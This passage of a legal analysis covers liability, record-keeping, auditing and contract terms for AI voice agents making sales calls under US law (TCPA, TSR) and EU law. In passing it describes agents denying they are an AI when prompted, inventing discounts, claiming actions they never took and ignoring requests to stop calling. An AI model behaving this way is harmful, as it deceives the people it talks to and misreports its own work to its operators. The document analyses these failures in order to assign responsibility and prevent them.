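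None of these tests was designed to measure how often a voice agent ignores a request to stop calling, which is the error most likely to lead to a TCPA claim.

### Why the end business answers first

Legally, a voice agent is a tool of whoever uses it, not an agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that US judges often follow, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". It adds that a program's malfunction has the same legal consequences as any other instrument's, even if neither the designer nor the user anticipated it. When a voice agent quotes $8,000 for a roof, the law treats the price much as if the company using the software had printed it in a brochure.

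That rule leaves open which company in the chain is using the software. If the roofing firm runs the agent from its own dashboard, the firm is the user. If the reseller runs it, the reseller is the user, and ordinary agency law determines whether the reseller had authority to quote prices for the firm. Either way, the roofing firm is usually responsible, because it wanted someone to talk to customers in its name.

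The best-known ruling on a business's responsibility for its software's words is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The actual policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages.

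The decision binds no other court, and the chatbot was probably much simpler than a modern voice agent. The decision also depended on a lack of care, which a business that tested its software thoroughly could dispute. An employer generally pays for a receptionist's careless statement to a customer even if it hired and trained her carefully, but a business that uses a tool is generally liable for negligence only if the business itself was careless. So a careful roofing firm might escape liability for its software's mistake when it would have paid for the same mistake by a person, which is hard to justify to a homeowner who lost the same amount either way.

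Under contract law, the firm may have to honor a discount the agent invented, even without proof that the firm was careless. The federal electronic signatures law of 2000 allows a contract made by software to be valid if the software's action is legally attributable to the business. If the agent offers 10% off and the homeowner accepts, the firm will have trouble backing out. It has a better argument if she persuaded the agent to sell her a roof for $1. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule in a United Nations model law, which makes the user of an automated system responsible for the resulting transactions unless the other side knew, or should have realized, that the system was acting in an unintended way. If the firm learns that the agent lied to win a job and keeps the job anyway, the homeowner could also argue that the firm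 ratified the agent's conduct.

Since January 1, 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording can cover every company from the model provider to the roofing firm. But AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable. A defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that another company was at fault. For example, the roofing firm can still blame the reseller's prompt.

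Most of the AI-voice suits of 2026 target the end business. One, a proposed class action in Texas over AI-generated calls seeking clients, names a Michigan mass tort law firm and two affiliates, according to Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls*. But suing the end business doesn't guarantee a win. TCPAWorld's *Delta Sticks the Landing* (2026) describes a customer who sued Delta under the TCPA over an exchange with its virtual assistant. A New York federal court dismissed the case. The customer had texted first to ask for a refund, so the exchange was not telemarketing, even if the replies were frustrating.

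### Whether a business can foresee or control the words

A roofing firm might object that it could not have predicted or prevented the sentence. Reed and colleagues take this objection seriously, noting that a company's responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the company took. They also cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who proposes that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless someone can explain how the system works.

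But the law does not usually require a defendant to have foreseen the exact event. Blycha and colleagues argue that foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, so an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. They are promoting a registration system for AI agents and rely largely on Australian and English cases, but US negligence law also looks at the general type of harm. The firm can know that an agent free to discuss prices will sometimes get one wrong, especially now that published tests have shown this, even if it can't know that the agent will offer Mrs. Jones 30% off on Tuesday.

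The firm also has more control than the objection suggests, because it chooses which kind of agent to use. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026) examines voice agents for debt collection in Thailand, where a collector who reaches someone other than the debtor may not disclose the debt. An agent that converses freely is not guaranteed to follow the required steps, whereas an older kind of voicebot is, because it moves through a fixed sequence. A business that picks the free-form agent because it sounds more natural has accepted some risk that it will miss a required step.

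A single call can combine scripted and unscripted speech. The agent can play a fixed notice, chat freely about the roof, and switch to a fixed sequence when the homeowner asks about price. The software can also limit what the agent can do. In *DuplexWorld*, Bhosale and colleagues built some of the rules into the agent's tools, so that the agent could not carry out a forbidden action whatever it said. A booking system that rejects any price below the approved minimum would protect the roofing firm in the same way, although the agent could still promise the homeowner a discount that the system would not record.

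For many calls, the objection would fail even if it were sound, because the TCPA's basic $500 per call does not depend on whether the caller foresaw the violation. Foreseeability matters more when a plaintiff seeks triple damages. The do-not-call provision also gives a defense to a company that has, with due care, set up and followed reasonable procedures to prevent violations. A company that never checked whether its agent records refusals can hardly rely on that defense.

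The objection is strongest when something changes without the firm's knowledge. If the model provider replaces its model and an agent that passed every test starts denying that it is an AI, the roofing firm has a good argument that a company further up the supply chain is at fault.

### When the reseller or platform answers

The prompt is the natural place to look first. If the reseller wrote "never say you are AI", the agent's denial was barely unscripted, and the *RealityTest* results suggest that the instruction would usually work. If the prompt told the agent to "do whatever it takes to get the appointment" and it made up a discount, that was also barely unscripted, and the reseller could hardly call it unforeseeable.

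Even a good prompt does not prevent every error. In *Context2Agent Bench*, Devanathan and colleagues (2026) separated mistakes in building an agent from mistakes in running it. An AI builder read a company's documents and chats, created a customer support agent, and updated it as policies changed. The researchers tested the agents on 668 support tickets in 15,571 text conversations. They attributed a failure to the builder if the agent lacked a rule it needed, and to the agent if it had every relevant rule and still got the outcome wrong. Most failures came from agents that had all the relevant rules.

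This finding means that a plaintiff can't infer a bad prompt from a bad answer alone. But a correct price list in the prompt doesn't clear the reseller of blame on its own, because the reseller also decides how the agent looks things up, which questions it asks and how much testing it gets before the first call. The study also found severe failures in every model when company policy had gaps or customers corrected themselves partway through, and a reseller can test for both.

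The platform decides how good a model to pay for, and the reseller may never see that decision. Two of the systems in *EVA-Bench* used the same speech recognition, but the one running GPT-5.4 averaged 0.75 for faithfulness and the one running the smaller GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.27. The better system was also slower, taking more than five seconds on average to reply when it had to look something up, and people on the phone dislike silence. Picking the faster, less faithful model for sales calls is a design decision, and a platform that knew about the difference should have to defend it.

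*Mobley v. Workday* suggests another way to hold a platform liable. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and all of them turned him down. He alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday said it was only a supplier. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants. In May 2025 the judge provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. The court has not found that Workday discriminated.

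*Mobley* is consistent with treating software as a tool, because the alleged agent is the company, Workday. By analogy, a platform that decides which homeowners qualify for a discount is doing work the roofing firm's staff used to do, while one that only applies a price list looks more like an ordinary supplier. The analogy is limited because Mobley's direct claim against Workday relied on federal discrimination laws, which define "employer" to include an employer's agents. A homeowner who sues a platform over a false price would need another law that makes the platform answerable to her.

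Product liability could supply one, but only for some kinds of harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbots. The federal judge in Florida allowed her claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Applied to a voice agent, this distinction would cover a complaint that the software has no reliable way to detect a refusal, which concerns its design, but not a complaint about a particular sentence the agent said.

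Product liability generally compensates people for injury or damaged property, not for lost money alone. A homeowner who misses out on a promised discount therefore has no product claim. She might have one if the agent told her that a storm-damaged roof was safe to walk on and she was hurt when it collapsed. US product law can treat a company that sells another's product under its own brand as the manufacturer, which could make the reseller liable, but it is unclear whether courts would extend that rule to rented software.

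### When the model provider answers

The judge in *Garcia* also let claims against Google continue, partly on the theory that Google had supplied its language model as a component and helped build it into the app. Under ordinary product law, a component's maker is liable if the component is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in fitting it into a product and this made the product defective. The second ground might cover a model provider whose engineers help a platform tune a sales agent, but would not cover one that only sells access to a general model.

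Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, give a good reason for caution about extending responsibility to the model provider. The same model might write children's stories, draft contracts and sell roofs, and each use carries different risks. A rule aimed at the model has to ignore those differences, so they recommend regulating particular uses and everyone involved in them. Their argument about regulation also applies to lawsuits, because a model provider ordinarily doesn't know the details of a particular use, such as what a roof should cost.

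*Lowry v. OpenAI*, the December 2025 suit over Fresh Start Group's texts, takes the opposite approach and also names Twilio as a defendant. According to TCPAWorld's *OpenAI Liable for Robocalls/Texts*, the plaintiff seeks to represent everyone in the US who was on the do-not-call list, had not given OpenAI consent, and received a marketing message generated on an OpenAI platform. The post says the suit faces "massive hurdles" and that a class that broad would never succeed, but that the suit might have some merit if OpenAI knew, or should have known, that customers were constantly using its products to break the law.

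OpenAI has a strong defense under the 2015 factors because choosing who receives a message counts for more than writing it. The suit also faces the Seventh Circuit's ruling that a text is not a "telephone call". Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *North Carolina Federal Court Dismisses TCPA Text Message Class Action* reports that Judge Eagles, who presided over *Krakauer*, followed that ruling, and that courts in West Virginia and Texas ruled the other way. A Pennsylvania federal court ruled in June 2026 that a text is a call, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Message Received* (2026). A suit over a voice agent's calls would avoid that dispute. No ruling on OpenAI's liability in *Lowry* appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

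California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, involves agents that OpenAI was running itself. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, following alleged cyberattacks by its own agents. A ruling for California would not make OpenAI responsible for a roofer's sales calls, but it could help define what safeguards a court expects from a model developer.

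### What European law does differently

In the US, a white-label brand has little effect on who is legally considered to have made a call. It matters much more in the EU. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk AI system already on the market becomes its "provider". The provider must manage risks, test the system, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. The original provider has to cooperate, and a contract can divide the work differently.

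Most voice agents would not trigger this rule. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, an AI agent is generally an "AI system" under the Act but not necessarily a high-risk one, and most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. A voice agent could count as high-risk if it does one of these jobs:

- interviews or screens job applicants
- assesses whether someone is creditworthy
- assesses risk or sets prices for life or health insurance
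- sorts emergency calls by urgency
- infers callers' emotions from their voices

Booking roof inspections is not on the list. But if a reseller sets up a general-purpose receptionist to screen job applicants, Article 25 can make the reseller the provider even if it keeps the original brand, because it has changed the system's purpose. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for uses like those listed above, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

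Article 50 sets a separate duty that also applies to ordinary voice agents. Since August 2, 2026, providers must design systems that talk with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. A company that has a system developed and markets it under its own name can be a provider for this purpose too, so a white-label reseller may have the duty directly. An instruction never to admit to being an AI would be very hard to reconcile with this duty.

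The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It counts software as a product and treats a company that puts its name on a product as the manufacturer, whatever the product's risk level under the AI Act. A white-label reseller therefore can't send an injured person to the platform instead. The makers of defective components are liable too, which could include a model provider. Blycha and colleagues point out that the test for a defect takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. But the directive covers only injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, so, like US product law, it wouldn't compensate a homeowner for a missing discount.

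### Who should answer

There is a good case for making the company that profits from the call pay for the software's mistakes. The roofing firm gets the job and saves a receptionist's wages, and if it did not have to pay for those mistakes, it would have little reason to choose a more careful vendor over a cheaper one. The homeowner also knows the firm's name and may have a contract with it. Society already expects a bakery to pay when its delivery driver hits a parked car, even though the baker was not driving. The weakness of this argument is that everyone in the chain profits. A platform that earns a few cents a minute from thousands of roofers may make more from voice agents than any of them, and a small firm may be unable to evaluate a language model or pay a large court judgment.

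The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a different principle in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which is to place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. One platform can fix a faulty opt-out tool for all its customers in an afternoon, while a thousand roofers could each spend a week and achieve nothing. Reed and colleagues reach a similar position for regulation. They would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible, but also assign responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Applied to common failures of voice agents, the principle would probably give these answers:

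| Failure | Cheapest preventer | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|
| Agent invents a discount | Reseller | List the approved offers and send other price requests to a person |
| Agent offers last month's price | End business | Tell the reseller before the price changes |
| Agent denies being an AI | Whoever wrote the prompt | Delete any instruction to hide it and add a fixed disclosure |
| Agent claims to have done something it has not | Platform | Allow a confirmation only after the software reports success |
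| Agent ignores a refusal | Platform | Run a separate check that ends the call and blocks the number |
| Model disregards clear instructions far more often than its provider reported | Model provider | Correct the model or warn customers |

This approach divides responsibility most fairly among the companies, but it would be hard on the homeowner if she had to identify the responsible company before suing. Reed and colleagues observe that no company in an AI supply chain has a complete picture of it. Devanathan and colleagues could assign blame for each failure only because they had the agent's files, the correct rules and every transcript, while a homeowner has only her memory of a phone call.

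The case for holding the model provider liable only for defects rests partly on what the provider knows and partly on what broader liability would cause. If OpenAI had to pay for every illegal message its models helped write, it would either cut off small resellers or charge lawful businesses for the risk. TCPAWorld expects "swift and cruel" changes for companies that rely on ChatGPT for outreach, in response to *Lowry* alone. Defects are hard to define because every model makes mistakes. Failing to follow one instruction in a thousand is probably not a defect if the provider is open about it, but concealing a much higher failure rate looks like one. The hardest example is a model that obeys an order to deny being an AI, because it is doing what its customer asked. In the US, the customer seems mainly at fault, but a provider that knows one sentence can produce the lie, and could train its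 model to refuse, has a weaker excuse each year.

These positions can be partly reconciled, because a court can decide who pays the homeowner separately from who finally bears the loss. The end business, here the roofing firm, should normally compensate her, since she can find it and it chose to have software speak for it. It should then be able to recover the money from whichever company could most easily have prevented the failure, and from the model provider if the model was defective. Recovery depends on proof, so if nobody kept the prompt, price list and model version in use on the day of the call, the roofing firm will probably bear the whole loss, whoever was at fault.

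## Keeping records and auditing each company in the chain

Federal law requires companies to keep some, but not all, of the records that would show which company caused a bad call. The TSR's record-keeping section, 16 CFR 310.5, dates from 1995, and the FTC left it unchanged until 2024. By then the agency often had to send legal demands to several phone companies to learn who had made a call, and some of them had already deleted their records. The call logs that survived didn't show what the caller had said. The 2024 amendments, which the FTC explains in *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024), require sellers and telemarketers to keep much more themselves.

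### What the rule requires

The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It requires these records, among others:

| Record | What it must include | Keep for five years from |
|---|---|---|
| Each call | Both phone numbers, time, length, seller, product, script, caller ID, outcome and any transfer | The record's creation |
| Scripts, advertisements and prerecorded messages | Each substantially different script or advertisement, and each unique recording | Its last use |
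| Consent | Name, number, date, purpose, the request as the person saw or heard it, and the answer | The record's creation |
| Service providers that help deliver calls | The contract, its date and the period it covers | The contract's expiry |
| Requests to stop | Name, number, date, seller, product and the company that called | The record's creation |
| Registry checks | Who accessed the registry, when, with which account and for which campaign | The record's creation |

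The FTC chose a five-year retention period because that is how long it has to seek civil penalties. Companies must record call times in Coordinated Universal Time, to the nearest second, which helps investigators match one company's log with another's.

A company can prove consent with a screenshot that accurately shows both the web page and what the person submitted. The FTC warned that an IP address with a timestamp is not enough. Where the TSR accepts spoken consent, the company must record the question as well as the answer. The FTC first proposed accepting a copy of the script in place of the recorded question, but changed its mind after EPIC and state attorneys general objected, partly because an industry group had said that good telemarketers depart from their scripts. Voice agents also depart from their prompts, so a saved prompt is poor evidence of what an agent asked.

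The rule does not require recording every call, and it doesn't mention prompts or AI models. A prompt probably counts as a script, which would make each substantially different version a required record. But a reseller could keep everything in the table and still be unable to show what its agent told a homeowner or which model was running.

Each call record must also state whether the call used a prerecorded message, so a voice-agent company has to decide whether its AI's speech counts as one, which is unsettled. The FTC said the term includes "any digital or sound technologies" that telemarketers use to convey a verbal message, which seems broad enough to cover an AI voice. But it then said the rule applies to cloned voices only to the extent that the cloning "creates a prerecorded message". A company whose agent opens with a fixed recording should log that recording and keep a copy, even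 if it decides that the agent's live replies are not prerecorded messages.

The roofing firm may not have to follow this section. The TSR exempts most calls when the sale and any payment happen only after a face-to-face sales presentation. Calls to book inspections seem to qualify if the firm then sells the roof in person, but not if the agent takes a deposit. But the do-not-call, recorded-message and calling-hours rules still apply to exempt calls, so the firm would want the same records to prove it obeyed them.

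### Who has to keep the records

The duty to keep records falls only on sellers and telemarketers. If a reseller runs the roofing firm's campaign, the reseller is ordinarily the telemarketer and the firm is the seller. A platform that only supplies the software has no duty under this section to keep transcripts, even if it holds the only copies. The model provider has no such duty either, nor does a lead generator that only sells numbers.

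The telemarketer must keep its contract with each service provider it uses to deliver calls, and the FTC included suppliers of voice-cloning technology. A trade group asked the agency to make each company responsible only for providers it had contracted with directly. The FTC refused, but it excluded providers that have no business relationship with either the seller or the telemarketer. The reseller therefore has to keep its contract with the platform, but possibly no one has to keep the platform's contract with the model provider.

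The seller and telemarketer can divide the recordkeeping by written agreement, and then neither has to duplicate the other's records. Both are responsible for any record the agreement doesn't clearly assign, and for all the records if there is no agreement. If the telemarketer takes on the recordkeeping, the seller must still have procedures to ensure that it is done and must retain access to the records. So a clause such as "the agency handles compliance" doesn't end the roofing firm's duties.

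EPIC wanted the FTC to make both the seller and the telemarketer keep records, because a seller could otherwise leave the recordkeeping to an overseas telemarketer beyond the reach of US courts. It also wanted sellers to audit their telemarketers by asking them to produce records. The FTC required only a right of access. EPIC's audit is still a good idea, since a right of access is useless if the records don't exist. The firm could pick ten calls each month and ask the reseller for the complete file on each.

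Every missing or inaccurate record is a separate violation. Sirius XM, the radio company, asked the FTC to count one violation for each type of record instead, and the agency declined. Companies have 30 days to correct an error in their call records after discovering it, provided the error was temporary and inadvertent and they already had procedures, training and monitoring in place. If a reseller closes, its principal must keep the records. The former owner of a three-person agency might not do that, so a small firm is better off regularly taking its own copies.

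### The safe harbor for mistaken calls

The TSR also excuses some calls to people on the registry and people who have opted out. To qualify, a seller or telemarketer must show that its routine practice included all of the following:

- written do-not-call procedures that it actually put in place
- training for its staff and for any company helping it comply
- a list of numbers it may not call
- a process for screening calls against that list and a copy of the registry no more than 31 days old, with records of the process
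- monitoring and enforcement of the procedures

The call must also have resulted from an error, not from a failure to obtain the information needed to honor a request. A reseller that loaded yesterday's suppression list by mistake might qualify, but a roofing firm that never arranged to receive opt-outs from its reseller would be much less likely to.

A training requirement is an odd fit for software, and no court appears to have applied one to a voice agent. The nearest equivalent is probably the platform's written settings and test results, which the firm can't collect if it doesn't know the platform exists.

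The safe harbor does not protect recorded sales messages sent without consent or artificial-voice calls that break the TCPA. It also does not set an acceptable rate of do-not-call errors. The TSR sets a percentage allowance only for abandoned calls, which is up to 3% of answered calls over 30 days.

### What the Dish court ordered

Dish promised state attorneys general in 2009 that it would monitor its dealers, but it could show only that it had told them about the terms of that promise, according to the National Law Review. In her May 2017 order, Eagles found that Dish did monitor the sales calls of SSN, the dealer in *Krakauer*, to make sure SSN was offering approved terms.

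Dish's compliance staff referred complaints to the dealer, while SSN sent the complaints it received to Dish and waited for instructions. In late 2008, SSN left Dish's emails about complaints unanswered for more than four months. SSN then said it had no records of the calls, which Dish's rules required it to keep, and Dish took no action.

In the government's case, the *Order for Permanent Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of Illinois, 2017) replaced promises with duties that outsiders could check. The right-hand column adapts those duties to a roofing firm that hires a reseller.

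| What the order required of Dish | Equivalent for the roofing firm |
|---|---|
| Hire a compliance expert, then carry out the expert's plan | Have someone other than the reseller review the setup before launch |
| Prove that each major dealer met the safe harbor, or refuse its orders for two years | Refuse bookings from an agency that cannot produce its records |
| Send the governments call records, consent records and complaints twice a year for ten years | Collect the same files from the agency every month |
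| Submit to court-approved surprise inspections and to investigators posing as consumers | Make test calls that the agency does not know about |
| Warn a noncompliant dealer within two days and drop it if it has not complied within 30 | Pause the campaign the same day, because software can make thousands of calls in 30 |
| Drop any dealer that telemarkets without written permission | Ask how each booking began |

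In *United States of America et al v. Dish Network LLC*, Judge Myerscough (2017) declined Dish's request to narrow the order to outgoing calls. Some dealers had used recordings that invited people to press 1, and when people did, the call looked like an incoming one to the telemarketer. A voice agent's transfer could look the same in the roofing firm's phone log, so an audit of outgoing calls alone would miss it. However, Myerscough agreed to limit the record-keeping to Dish's internal records, because covering every retailer would have burdened thousands of small businesses.

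There is little evidence on how well the order worked. In February 2018 the federal and state governments, supported by two experts, told the court they were not satisfied that Dish and its major dealers had met the order's initial requirements. Dish asked for a hearing, and the judge planned one for that summer, according to a later opinion in the same case (Myerscough, 2018). The 2020 settlement kept the compliance measures in force and required reports twice a year until 2027, according to the Department of Justice. There appears to be no published count showing whether illegal calls fell. The FTC's orders against Globex and XCast relied on screening customers, and there seems to be no public measure of how well that worked either.

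Before the order, Dish failed to use its contractual powers to check the dealer's lists. Drawing on the case, the FTC advised other businesses to monitor the companies that market for them as well as their own staff.

### Which company holds which record

Checking a voice agent is harder than checking a dealer because the evidence sits with more companies:

| Company | Records it is often alone in holding | Who needs access | What nobody can establish without them |
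|---|---|---|---|
| Lead generator | The consent page as the person saw it, and the submission | Reseller, end business | Whether the person agreed to this seller's calls |
| End business | Complaints to its staff, dated price lists, opt-outs from its other agencies | Reseller | Whether the agent had current prices and a complete suppression list |
| Reseller | Each version of the prompt, who uploaded each list, who started each campaign | End business | Who made the call, and whether the agent was following instructions |
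| Platform | Audio, transcripts, the time of each opt-out, the model used on each call | Reseller and end business, for their own calls | What the agent said and whether the software did what it promised |
| Model provider | The history of changes to the model | Platform, which should pass on notices | Whether a change in the model explains a change in behavior |
| Originating carrier | Its own call log, the caller-ID grade, traceback requests | Platform; regulators | Whether the platform's log is complete |

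According to *TCPA*, a guide from the voice platform SignalWire, the company places the call and provides recording tools, but leaves its customer to check consent, opt-outs and calling hours before each call. SignalWire advises customers to save the transcript and a reference to the consent they relied on. The guide's sample code also logs each call the software blocked and why, which would be useful evidence that a do-not-call process was working.

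According to the guide, recording is off unless the customer turns it on, and customers can delete logs on their own schedule, so evidence may be missing. The guide recommends keeping recordings for at least four years, the TCPA's time limit for lawsuits, but the TSR requires five years for a recording that serves as proof of spoken consent.

A white-label contract makes several of these problems worse. When a homeowner sues, the roofing firm must make sure nobody deletes the evidence, but it can't ask a platform it has never heard of to save a recording. If the reseller has closed or stopped answering by then, the firm may find out who holds the call records only after they are gone. In *Krakauer*, the equivalent records, from SSN's dialing company, identified the numbers SSN had called.

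A reseller that hides its platform also makes it hard for the seller to get the access to records that the TSR requires. The reseller has to keep its platform contract, and the seller has to retain access to records the reseller creates on its behalf. The reseller might argue that a contract covering all its clients isn't such a record. That would be a weak reason to refuse, because the reseller could black out the price. The seller can avoid the argument by asking, before the first call, for the platform's name and for confirmation that the platform will preserve records on request.

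### How many calls to check

Software can check every number and time in a call log against the registry, the suppression list and legal calling hours, so auditors don't need to sample calls to find these violations. Their time is better used on questions that require judgment, such as whether the agent understood a refusal or whether the consent page covered the call.

If an auditor picks 300 calls at random from a campaign of 20,000 and finds no violation, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the campaign's calls were illegal. If a share *p* of all calls were illegal, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean calls gives approximately the same limit. The campaign could still include about 200 illegal calls, which would create $100,000 in liability if each broke the TCPA's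 voice rule at $500 a call.

To lower the limit to 0.1%, or 20 calls, the auditor would need about 3,000 clean calls. At three minutes each, that means 150 hours of listening, compared with 15 hours for 300 calls. If exactly 20 of the 20,000 calls were illegal, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 74% of the time. If the auditor found one violation in 300 calls, the true rate could be as high as about 1.6%, or about 315 of the 20,000 calls.

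The choice of which calls to sample can matter more than the number. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 people asked the agent to stop calling. A random sample of 300 calls would include only about 15 of those requests. Even if the agent handled all 15 correctly, it could still have ignored up to 18% of the requests, or about 180. If the auditor instead draws all 300 from the 1,000 calls with refusals, finding no failures limits the total to about eight. The auditor can also sample specifically from calls that use a new lead source or a new prompt, since a fault in either tends to affect many calls.

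These figures assume that the auditor chose the calls at random and recognized every violation. If a reseller picks which 300 calls to show its client, those calls are not a random sample.

### Letting software review the transcripts

A language model can read all 20,000 transcripts, which avoids the problem of sample size, but it will misclassify some calls. Suppose 200 of the calls are illegal, and the software catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the legal ones. It would flag 576 calls, of which 180 would be real violations. Checking 576 calls by hand is far easier than checking 20,000, but the software would miss the other 20 violations. Those would make up about 0.1% of the calls it passed, so a follow-up sample of 300 of them would usually contain no violations.

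In practice, error rates depend on the question the software has to answer. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, had language models classify published reports of AI incidents, a different task that offers a rough comparison. Their main model's agreement with a human on 100 incidents was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But when that model and a smaller one each named the organization that deployed the AI, their agreement with each other ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 over three runs. An auditor should therefore measure the software's accuracy separately for missed refusals, false prices and denials of being an AI, because a good overall score can hide poor accuracy in one of these categories.

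Transcripts can also contain the mistake that caused the violation. If speech recognition drops the "don't" from "don't call me", the agent will misunderstand the homeowner, and a reviewer reading the same transcript will see nothing wrong. Someone therefore has to listen to the audio of at least some calls. If an outside company reviews the calls, it also receives the homeowner's words, so the notice and consent have to cover it too.

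The most useful automated check may be to compare call transcripts with the actions the software recorded. In SignalWire's sample code, the language model has to recognize a request to stop and then trigger a function that blocks the number. If it misses the request, the software logs no opt-out event, so a report that counts only those events won't show the failure. The reviewer should search for transcripts that contain a request to stop but have no matching entry in the suppression list.

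### Test calls after a model update

An audit of last month's calls provides little evidence about an agent that runs on a different model today. Suppose the model is updated before the last 500 calls of the campaign, and the update makes ten of those calls illegal. A random sample of 300 from all 20,000 calls would miss all ten about 86% of the time. The platform needs to log the model version for every call so that the auditor can examine those 500 separately.

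It is better to find the fault before the update reaches homeowners. The platform or reseller can run a fixed set of test conversations on both the old and new versions. The set should include refusals in many different wordings, questions about whether the agent is human, and pleas for a discount, some of them with background noise. Testers need to repeat each test because an agent can answer the same question differently each time. Software can play the homeowner, so 3,000 test refusals are much cheaper than 3,000 reviewed calls and don't disturb anyone. If the agent handled all 3,000 correctly, that would put its failure rate for those refusals below about 0.1%, though real people will phrase some in ways the testers didn't think of.

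Each refusal test should also confirm that the software blocked the number. The roofing firm can run a small version of this test on its own. It adds an employee's phone number to the list it gives the reseller, the employee tells the agent to stop calling, and the firm waits to see whether the agent calls again. The firm should repeat the test every few weeks, even if nobody has announced an update, because a model provider's notice may reach only the platform.

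## Dividing the loss by contract, with a worked case

Good records can show which company caused an illegal call. Whether that company repays the one the plaintiff sued depends mostly on their contracts, because the TCPA has no rule for sharing a loss among defendants. These contracts usually rely on an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another company's loss. Large companies negotiate indemnities line by line, but a roofing firm or a three-person reseller usually accepts the terms on the vendor's website, which the vendor's lawyers wrote to protect the vendor.

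### What the vendors' terms require

Under OpenAI's *Services Agreement* (2025), a customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what people do through an application the customer built. A voice platform that uses OpenAI's models is therefore responsible to OpenAI for what resellers and roofing firms do through the platform, even if OpenAI has never dealt with them. The customer may not resell access to its account, which stops a platform from sharing its OpenAI login but not from selling its own product. OpenAI (2026) kept both clauses in the version for US government buyers.

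ElevenLabs sells both voice models and a complete voice-agent product, so it can be the model provider and the platform on the same call. Under ElevenLabs' *Disclosure requirements*, the customer must tell people immediately before a conversation that they are dealing with an AI and that the conversation is being recorded. The customer must also tell them that ElevenLabs and outside language-model companies may receive the conversation. A reseller that hides its suppliers would have trouble giving that notice. ElevenLabs can supply phone numbers from outside carriers, but the customer gets only a revocable right to use the numbers for its own business.

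Vapi's *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid resale, while Synthflow's *Subscriber Terms* (2026) include a white-label plan. Synthflow's *General Terms and Conditions for Direct Use* (2026) cover US businesses that buy the software for themselves.

| Term | Vapi | Synthflow, white-label | Synthflow, US direct use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale | Forbidden | Allowed under the reseller's brand | Forbidden |
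| Consent | Customer must obey the law | Reseller guarantees it has the consents needed to supply its data | Customer gives the same guarantee |
| Customer's indemnity | Covers claims from its use of the service and names the TCPA | Covers claims from use of the software or its output, unless Synthflow acted deliberately or with gross negligence | Same |
| Platform's indemnity | Intellectual property claims only | None | None |
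| Limit on the platform's liability | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | No dollar figure; for ordinary negligence, only foreseeable loss from breaching an essential duty | Same |
| Suspension | Immediate if the use could create material legal liability | Possible if a breach threatens the software, after reasonable efforts to give notice | Same |
| Right to audit | None | None | None |
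| Governing law | California | Germany | Delaware |

None of these terms specifies who must get a homeowner's agreement to a sales call. The customer has that duty because the terms require it to obey the law or guarantee its data. The guarantee in Synthflow's terms only loosely covers agreement to calls, since permission to give a platform someone's phone number is not permission to call them.

On the white-label plan, the reseller must impose Synthflow's obligations on its customers and is liable for their violations as if it had committed them. If a roofing firm misuses the agent, Synthflow can therefore demand payment from the reseller. The reseller's customers have no contract with Synthflow, so the roofing firm has no contract claim against Synthflow if the software fails. A US reseller with its own claim against Synthflow would ordinarily have to bring it in Berlin.

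The reseller must also resolve complaints that Synthflow forwards to it, "in particular about spam calls". This puts the work on the reseller, but Synthflow has still received the complaints and can't later say it had no warning.

Marketing agencies can still be part of the chain despite Vapi's ban on resale. Someone who accepts Vapi's terms as a customer's representative also binds that customer, provided the representative has authority. A roofing firm could owe Vapi an indemnity for TCPA claims because its marketing agency clicked "accept". An agency that sells the software under its own brand needs a signed order form or master agreement that allows this, since either one overrides the published terms.

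Published terms also change. Vapi's *Terms of Service* (2025) covered customers for claims arising from Vapi's own gross negligence or violations of law, as well as for intellectual property claims. The September 2026 version drops that wider promise but is fairer to customers about termination. Vapi must now usually give them ten days to fix a breach before ending the service, whereas the older terms let it cut them off immediately for any breach. A reseller should save the version it accepted, since a lawsuit may arrive years later.

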